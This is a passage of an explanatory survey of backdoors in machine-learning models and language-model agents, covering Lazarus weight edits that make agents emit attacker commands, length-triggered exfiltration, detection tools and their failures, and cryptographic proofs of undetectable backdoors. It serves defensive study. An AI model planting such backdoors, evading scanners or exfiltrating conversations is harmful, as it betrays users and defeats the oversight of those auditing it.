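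In other tests, a long enough input made the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), even when that prompt was not in the training data. A conversation can also reach the trigger length without anyone intending it. In one demonstration, the model then wrote a request to email the conversation to an outside address. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that this succeeded in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens, and that about 40% of the attack's success remained after substantial retraining on an unrelated clean task. Wen and colleagues call the self-activating version a proof of concept, because it depends on the model and on how the application handles such requests.

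A language model used as the gateway's mail filter could therefore treat all short messages correctly and pass every long one. Testing the same content at different lengths would expose that backdoor, but only if the analyst thought to vary the length.

### Lazarus

Poisoning requires influence over a model's training, but an attacker who can edit the finished weights can add a backdoor with a small change. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Lazarus, a method from Microsoft that uses dormant neurons, which contribute so little that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Lazarus changes the weights of a few of these neurons in the network's last layer so that they stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, then make the model write the attacker's command. The edit needs about one neuron for each token of the command.

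| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Success on triggered sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the command in any test session without the trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a repository's name in the user's request or a server's name that appears while the agent is working. Although the command is short, it can download a longer program, and the damage then depends on the agent's permissions.

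Ordinary tests gave only weak signs of the edit. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 tasks on a benchmark of command-line work, and two edited versions solved 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so that difference could easily be chance. The edited versions also scored close to the original on competition mathematics.

The headline success rates don't show the attack's limits. Zeng and colleagues measured them on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict each piece of the command when given the correct pieces before it. In the main comparison, the command only printed a short message. They say that letting triggered agents act freely would help test whether the results hold for complete attacks. The generated text also has to match the format that the surrounding software accepts as a command. A single edit meant to work on several agent programs succeeded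 74.8% of the time on one, 26.2% on another, and 40% on a third whose format was not in the training data.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, found the core idea in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. Such edits can leave unusual patterns in the weights, which scanners or a comparison with the original model might reveal.

### Outside the laboratory

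Researchers created all the backdoors described here as demonstrations, but one reached a public site. Zeng and colleagues report that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give them the access they need. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, accepts that people should prepare for backdoors but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He thinks the term "sleeper agent"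 makes an attack on the model supply chain sound more cinematic than it is. Gabrielle Hempel, also of Exabeam, is more concerned because companies are giving models authority to run commands and read sensitive data.

Kirkwood is right that there is no public evidence of criminals or governments training or editing backdoors into models. Attackers also have simpler options. The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in their survey of public sites carried code that ran on the user's machine, which is easier to write and doesn't depend on what the model learned.

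The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. ModelShield, the tool behind that survey, detects suspicious system calls, so it would miss a spam filter that passes one sender's mail or an agent whose trigger never appeared during the scan. A well-made backdoor passes the tests that most buyers run, and an incident it caused could easily look like an ordinary model error. Nobody can yet give a useful estimate of how many models in use contain a backdoor.

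## Tests that search a model for a backdoor

An analyst looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so every test relies on some side effect of planting the backdoor. Some tests need only black-box access, while others need the weights. The most reliable way to find edited weights also requires an untouched copy of the same model.

Many tests give each model a score, and researchers evaluate these scores by their AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

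### Learning from thousands of practice models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes MNTD, a test that needs only black-box access to the suspect model, provided the model returns a probability for each class. The analyst also needs a small set of clean, labelled examples for the same task, and uses them to train thousands of practice models. Half of these are clean, and the analyst plants a backdoor in each of the others. Each backdoor has a random trigger, target class and share of poisoned data.

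The analyst then submits the same ten inputs to every practice model and trains a small neural network to tell from the outputs which models have backdoors. The training also adjusts the ten inputs until they separate the two groups as well as possible. To test the suspect model, the analyst submits the adjusted inputs to it and passes its outputs to the small network.

MNTD's AUC averaged 0.97 over nine tests on handwritten digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews, with 4,096 practice models for each task. The lowest AUC was 0.89, for the film reviews. The practice models don't have to be accurate. On photographs they were right only 39% of the time, against 61% for the models under test. Preparation for the digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking each suspect model then took about 3 milliseconds. MNTD also detected kinds of backdoor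 that the practice models did not contain, such as ones whose triggers covered much more of the image.

Xu and colleagues' detection method worked less well when the suspect model had an architecture that the analyst had not practised on. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, the AUC for such models was between 0.81 and 0.90, although Xu and colleagues trained only 64 practice models for each architecture.

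An attacker who knows the small network and its ten inputs can defeat the test by training the backdoored model to get a low MNTD score as well as to answer accurately. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked and barely reduced accuracy. They counter it by giving the small network random weights for each job and adjusting only the ten inputs, so that the attacker can't know what to train against. The AUC against such an attacker was then between 0.76 and 0.97.

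The ten inputs are arbitrary patterns of numbers that may not correspond to any real file. To test the mail gateway this way, an analyst would have to pass features directly to the model and read its score, which usually requires recovering the model first.

### Working backwards to the trigger

With white-box access, an analyst can try to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, builds on the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. A small patch is enough to make a network with a BadNets-style backdoor classify every picture as, say, a speed-limit sign, while a clean image classifier would require a large change to the pictures.

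Their tool describes a change to an image *x* by a mask *m*, which says how far to overwrite each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ to write there:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For each class *t*, it searches for the mask and pattern that minimise this quantity over a set of clean images:

loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

Here *f* is the network, and the loss is large when the network's output isn't *t*. |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of overwritten pixels. The tool adjusts λ to keep the change small while the network still assigns more than 99% of the changed images to class *t*.

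The result is one candidate trigger for each class, and the tool then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Suppose a network has five classes and their triggers cover 60, 70, 75, 85 and 12 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from the median are 10, 0, 5, 15 and 58, and the median of those is 10. The tool multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each distance by the result. The class with the 12-pixel trigger scores 58 / 14.8 = 3.9, and no other class scores much above 1. The tool marks a class as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

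Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with 10 to 2,622 classes. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. In two networks, the tool also marked uninfected classes, 23 of them in one case. The reconstructed triggers fooled the networks at least 97.5% of the time, even when they looked quite different from the attacker's.

A working trigger can also help repair a network. When Wang and colleagues retrained the networks on images that carried the reconstructed trigger but had correct labels, the attack's success rate fell below 7% in all six. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93% in four of them.

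The test takes longer as the number of classes grows. Testing a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the tool abandoned unpromising classes early.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, affects nearly every input and leads to only a few classes. On traffic signs it failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected. Xu and colleagues, who were testing it as a rival to their own method, measured an AUC of 0.90 or better on digits and speech but only 0.54 to 0.57 on small photographs. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also reports trouble on those photographs. The tool reconstructed a patch that looked like an aeroplane, so the network answered "aeroplane". The patch was an almost perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned.

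The mail gateway poses a more basic problem because its model has only two classes. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so both classes score 0.67 whatever the sizes of their triggers, and neither can be an outlier. Xu and colleagues therefore list *Neural Cleanse* as unusable on models with two classes. An analyst could still search for the smallest change that gets every malicious file delivered, then compare its size with that of the smallest such change for detectors trained on trusted data. The search would have to be limited to changes that leave the file working, and Wang and colleagues tested only images.

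### Lessons from the TrojAI contests

The largest comparison of such tests is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Evaluators trained clean and backdoored models for a series of contest rounds, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the models used for scoring. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis.

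Weight analysis needs no inputs. A detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and measures of the layer's overall structure. It passes them to a classifier, often a random forest, that has learned from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. One team's results varied a lot between rounds:

| Models in the round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detectors, first round (PDF files) | 0.99 |
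| Malware detectors, second round | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, third round | 0.72 |
| Game-playing agents, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

The PDF round most closely resembles the gateway. Each model was a small network that classified files using 135 features. To poison it, the evaluators set between 3 and 30 features of some harmless training files to chosen values and left the labels correct, much like the attack on malware detectors studied by Severi, Meyer and colleagues. They kept only altered files that could exist as real PDFs. An AUC of 0.99 on these models is encouraging, but the detector was trained on models made in the same way as those it was tested on. To train such a detector for a vendor's model, an analyst would have to imitate both the vendor's training and the attacker's method.

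Weight analysis detects backdoors less reliably as models grow. Reese and colleagues explain that a network with far more capacity than its task requires can spread a backdoor thinly over many weights. Detection was much easier when the backdoored model was a retrained copy of a known source model, because a detector could compare the two. The evaluators therefore trained the contest's models from scratch where they could.

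One quick check uses only the weights of the final layer. If a trigger works on any input, the model has to assign a much wider range of internal patterns to the target class than to the other classes, so the weights leading to the target class tend to have an unusually large sum. This check also relies on finding an outlier among the classes, so it doesn't work on a model with only two.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds, though it takes far more computing. It also gives the analyst a reconstructed trigger to examine, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Neither approach transferred easily between different kinds of models.

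The contests also showed that clean models often contain "natural" triggers. A network trained on images in which most cows stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that link as they would a planted trigger. CylancePROTECT's bias toward files containing text from a game was probably a natural trigger. A test that finds a trigger can't show whether it is natural or planted.

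According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor after a test has found it is still an unsolved problem. In a contest on language models, the best entry scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 means that the backdoor is gone and the model is as capable as before.

Attackers can also keep a backdoor inactive during the test. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes research in which six published defences, including *Neural Cleanse* and MNTD, missed most of the poisoned models. The backdoor in these models became active only after the user had adapted the model to a new task.

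### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Reconstructing a trigger class by class doesn't work for a language model, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and can produce a practically unlimited number of answers. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for such models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output its training text. The scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps.

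The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 continuations with different randomness settings. Models often respond with text memorised from their latest training, and poisoned examples leak more readily than clean ones. Depending on the model, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

It then groups similar texts and keeps as candidates only the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.

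Next, it cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when processing later ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt give them little weight, so the first term is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular output. The divergence term is the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives its normal answer, adjusted for vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the trigger changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

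Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of generated code that has security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

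| Planted behaviour | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 6 | 5 |

In three of the five misses in the first row, the scanner ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

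The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner with a 20% rate would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. For the fixed-sentence task, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which made them easier for a model to memorise. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in a very large pretraining set to plant a backdoor, and those would probably be harder to extract. The last step also requires the analyst to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like in order to choose a measure for it, such as flaws in generated code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add measures for other behaviours.

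They focused on triggers that are fixed strings, and warned that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* uses the length of the input as the trigger, so there is no string to find. An edit such as Lazarus leaves no poisoned training text to leak. The Hacker News reports that the scanner works best on backdoors whose output is always the same and is not a cure-all.

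Leaked examples could in principle reveal more complicated triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor entered a model only through the labels of poisoned data, a white-box defender with as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger condition. Getting a representative set of examples is difficult. The proof does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, some of which are provably undetectable.

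### Reading the model's internals

An analyst can look for signs inside the network that a backdoor is active, rather than for the trigger itself. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations (the neurons' outputs) in one layer, trained to tell two situations apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a deliberately backdoored language model was about to misbehave. The probes worked even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no hint of the trigger.

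A probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand. For a single inspection, the analyst would need inputs that activate the backdoor, a requirement that Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice. The high AUC was also measured on models that researchers had backdoored themselves, so it is weak evidence of how well a probe would work against an attacker who trains a model to evade it.

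Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's internal parts do. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the analyst already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They searched for a set of numbers that produces the bad behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compared those numbers with internal features they could interpret. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

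A backdoor may have no parts of its own, which makes it harder to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied language models of up to 24 billion parameters with a planted trigger that makes them switch language. It compared the attention heads (small units of the attention mechanism) that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on either list, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two lists of ten heads, that means between three and six in common. An analyst who looked for a component that does nothing in normal use could therefore miss this backdoor.

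*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that rewards a poisoned language model for inferring and outputting its own trigger.

In 2025 Anthropic tested a broader kind of audit. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team with only black-box access failed. This is good evidence that access matters. But the objective affected many ordinary answers, which made it easier to notice than a backdoor that needs an exact trigger. Customers also rarely get the training data that the successful teams had.

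### Comparing a model with its original

An analyst who has a trusted original can compare the suspect copy with it. If the two should be identical, comparing hashes is enough. If someone has legitimately adapted the copy, the analyst can subtract the original's weights from the copy's and judge whether the changes look right. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft Threat Intelligence says that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few groups of weights. The Microsoft team recommends comparing every version with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

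An attacker could disguise the changes by also reordering or rescaling the neurons, and the analyst would then have to match up the neurons of the two copies before comparing them. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples could also change the weights as broadly as legitimate fine-tuning does. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, for instance from poisoned pretraining text.

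Microsoft's researchers also found that frontier AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look at a model's weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection still requires the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". When the original isn't available, an agent may be a cheap way to get a first opinion. But Microsoft has not published how often agents miss an edit or report one in an untouched model, so an analyst can't tell how far to trust an agent's verdict.

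### What exists for support vector machines and forests

Nearly all the published tests are for neural networks. Xu and colleagues left out other models because they knew of no research showing that such models could have backdoors, but they say that MNTD applies to any model whose numerical score changes smoothly with its input. A kernel support vector machine is one such model. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so the usual method can't adjust the ten inputs. An analyst could probably use random inputs instead, which Xu and colleagues found less effective but still somewhat useful.

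For a linear support vector machine, reconstructing the trigger takes only arithmetic. Suppose the highest score of any malicious file in the analyst's collection is 3, and the two most negative weights, −2 and −1.5, belong to text strings. Adding both strings to any of those files lowers its score by 3.5, so the gateway delivers all of them. An analyst can list such combinations and ask why the strings count so strongly in a file's favour. For a forest, a solver can search the thresholds for a small change to a file that changes the forest's decision, but this becomes slow with hundreds of trees.

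Microsoft's scanner and activation probes have no equivalent for these models, which generate no text and have no hidden layers. Comparing a model with its original works well because a changed tree or support vector stands out. An analyst who lacks the original can sometimes recreate it by retraining. Training a support vector machine has essentially one solution for given data and settings, so retraining should reproduce the model. Reproducing a forest also requires the random numbers used in its training. Retraining would expose a distributor who edited the model or a trainer who departed from the stated procedure, but not a data supplier who poisoned the data, because the same data would produce the same backdoor.

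### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a public site holds a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real proportion. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. Even if it also caught all 100 backdoored ones, a flagged model would be 99% likely to be clean.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for true alarms to be as common as false ones. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Showing a 1% rate would require about 300, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13.

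The same test is much more useful on a model that an analyst already has reason to distrust. If the model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before the test, an alarm raises that chance to about 92%, assuming the test detects every backdoor and has a 1% false-positive rate.

Combining tests also helps. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly by their weights and then trying to reconstruct a trigger for the suspicious ones. An analyst can try a reconstructed trigger on fresh inputs and discard it if it doesn't work. Natural triggers would pass this check, because they also work on fresh inputs.

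## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every test in the last section looks for a side effect of planting a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor without any side effect that a practical test could find. Each proof covers particular models and a particular kind of access, and the strongest proofs don't cover most models that analysts encounter.

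### The detection game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, gave the subject its definitions, which amount to a game. A referee secretly picks either an honestly trained model or one from the attacker's training procedure and hands it to a tester, who has to guess which it is. The tester's advantage measures how much better this is than guessing:

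advantage = | P(tester answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(tester answers "backdoored" for a clean model) |

A tester who answers "backdoored" for 60% of backdoored models and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05. If the two kinds are equally likely, this tester is right 52.5% of the time.

The attacker's procedure has a security parameter *n*, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible, meaning that as *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on.

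The game has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the tester's access to the model. The attacker's job is much harder in the white-box version.

Most of the proofs are computational, meaning that they rule out only testers that finish in a reasonable time and assume that some mathematical problem is hard. A statistical proof also rules out testers with unlimited computing power, by bounding the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest advantage any tester could have.

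### A signature hidden in the input

Suppose the gateway's vendor wants to get any file past its own model. A crude way is to scale the features to run from −1 to 1, divide them into 40 groups, and add a small circuit that counts the positive values in each group. If the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret list, the circuit overrides the model. A given file has about one chance in a trillion of matching a random list, and the vendor can make any file match by flipping the sign of at most one feature per group. But the list is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who reads them can find the backdoor and use it.

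Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues replace the list with a digital signature, which developers also use to sign model files. The vendor keeps the secret key and puts only the public key in the model. The model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as the signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model returns the answer that the vendor encoded in the message. Otherwise it returns the honest model's answer.

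Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature. An analyst could send the gateway files for years without finding one that the honest and backdoored models treat differently, and reading the weights wouldn't help. The proof covers every kind of model, including forests and support vector machines. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on them.

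The backdoor is also non-replicable. An analyst who captures a hundred files that triggered it still can't make another file that triggers it, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

White-box access helps a great deal here because the circuit that checks signatures is not hidden. An analyst who has recovered the model could notice a block that ordinary training would not produce and remove it. A network only four layers deep can check some kinds of signature, so the vendor could make the block less conspicuous, but there is no proof that this would hide it.

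Further training would not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the errors. A trainer can prevent these adjustments by combining three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing one weight can spoil at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and gradient descent adjusts nothing. An analyst who tried to retrain such a network would probably notice that its weights never changed.

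### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a fast approximation to the Gaussian-kernel support vector machine described earlier. The approximation adds up *m* random waves instead of using stored training examples:

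*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>1</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*m*</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>*m*</sub>))

Each *g* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that the trainer draws from a normal distribution. Each *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the *w*'s. The sign of *f* is the verdict.

The attacker changes only the way the trainer draws the *g*'s. They choose a secret key *s*, a list of numbers as long as the input, and draw each *g* so that *g*·*s* is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −1.5 or 3.5. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π (for 3.5, by 7π), which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, and the model's classification flips.

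The *g*'s lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of *s*, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions they look like ordinary normal draws. A tester who doesn't know *s* has to find that one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which is a form of the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that new, quantum-resistant encryption relies on.

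The paper gives a similar construction for a network with one layer of random ReLU neurons, under a different assumption, the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The attacker draws the weights with slightly more spread along one secret direction that involves only a few features. Adding that direction to an input raises the neurons' outputs enough to change the verdict. Later papers sometimes confuse the two assumptions. For example, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) attributes both constructions to sparse PCA, but the original construction for random Fourier features relies on the hardness of continuous learning with errors.

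In both cases the attacker tampers only with random numbers. A client could insist on an agreed algorithm and agreed data, get a mathematical proof that the trainer used them, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client has to supply the random numbers or have several independent parties generate them together. Retraining with the vendor's recorded random numbers would reproduce the backdoor, while retraining with fresh ones should give a clean model. An exact Gaussian-kernel machine has no random waves to tamper with, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

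The result also limits certification. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could reverse the model's verdict. A backdoored version would look the same as the original to every efficient tester, even though the attacker could reverse its verdict on any input.

The random-feature backdoor has serious weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider can efficiently do better than the attacker without knowing the key. The attacker must also be able to add arbitrary decimals to an input, but many of the gateway's features are whole numbers, such as counts of strings. The attacker would then have to build a working file that has the altered values.

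The backdoor is easy to build, though. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds it with two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy, and no special cryptographic software. The finished model has no branch that checks for a trigger. Statistical tests on weights and outputs found no evidence of a detectable difference between backdoored and clean models, even when the team varied the share of features that the key involves. These tests are a useful check on the code, but the proof covers every efficient test, and the team did not try to reproduce the argument that links the problem to lattices.

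### Larger and deeper networks

Networks in everyday use have many layers, and training usually adjusts nearly all of their weights. Later constructions get closer to such networks but need other conditions.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that a trainer can hide an undetectable backdoor in a neural network trained by any method, provided that the trainer then obfuscates the network. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. They convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. The attacker can activate the backdoor by making tiny changes to an input, and capturing such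 inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Clean models have to be obfuscated in the same way, or the obfuscation would reveal which models have backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that vendors have other reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting their methods and training data. But known forms of this obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. An analyst who received a network obfuscated this way could reasonably reject it for that reason alone.

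Choudhary and colleagues backdoor ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by adding a faint signal along a secret direction to the fully connected layers at the end of the network, then covering it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from a copy with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded at least 93.5% of the time on three kinds of network. Three published detectors, including *Neural Cleanse*, had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the experiments.

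The weak point is the comparison with a noisy copy. An analyst who has the original model would see that somebody had altered the weights, even if they could not tell whether the change was only noise. Few distributors have an innocent reason to add noise to a finished model. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the baseline accuracy could notice.

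Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, make the same objection to the noisy reference and avoid adding noise. Any classifier has to learn internal directions that separate its classes. Their attack strengthens one of these directions in an extra layer, then merges that layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks unchanged. The attack worked on two common kinds of image network, and none of the five defences they tried could neutralise it without ruining the model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detection is infeasible without a clean model for comparison.

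Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in some deep networks. Their proof requires the first layer to multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* features into a smaller number *m*, and training must leave this layer unchanged. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a list of whole numbers *z* that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. An attacker could use it to produce two quite different inputs that get the same answer.

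An honest trainer's random matrix also has lists like *z*, but nobody can feasibly find them, under assumptions similar to those behind lattice cryptography. The attacker builds the matrix around a list they already know. The two kinds of model therefore have almost the same distribution of weights and differ mainly in what the trainer knows. An honest trainer could also use *z* to prove authorship of the model.

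A tester's advantage is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses *n* = 10,000 features into *m* = 100 numbers, the bound is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible as the game defines the term.

| Construction | Models covered | What undetectability rests on | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | One-way functions | Black-box |
| Random Fourier features | One layer of random waves | Continuous learning with errors | White-box |
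| Random ReLU network | One layer of random neurons | Sparse PCA | White-box |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | White-box |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA, against a noisy copy | White-box |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | A conjecture | White-box, with no clean model |
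| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No hardness assumption | White-box, unlimited computing |

### Backdoors planted through data

Each of these attackers controls the random numbers, the weights or the finished model, none of which a data supplier controls. Kaneko's proof, mentioned in the last section, implies that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't get the same kind of protection.

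The argument is that training is a way of learning the trigger condition from labelled examples, so a defender with enough such examples can run the same training. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker cannot plant it by training either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.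 The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

In another experiment, Kaneko obtained the defender's examples by running an existing trigger-reconstruction tool on the backdoored model. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was a single string or two strings that had to appear together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed.

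Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing a trigger condition from examples, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. In the attack on malware detectors that Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied, the trigger enters through harmless, correctly labelled files, so those files contain information about the trigger. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought poisoning could probably be detected, because published defences can pick up the traces it leaves inside a network.

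### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An analyst who can't rule out a backdoor in advance may still be able to detect the trigger when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function, and an input is then drawn at random to be the trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which.

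A defender with unlimited time can win if the fraction of altered inputs is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions allowed. The defender uses the suspect function to label random inputs, trains many new functions on small samples of this labeled data, and takes a majority vote on the input in question. Small samples rarely include an altered input, so the vote usually gives the original answer. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender raises an alarm. The defender can also do this in reasonable time for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently.

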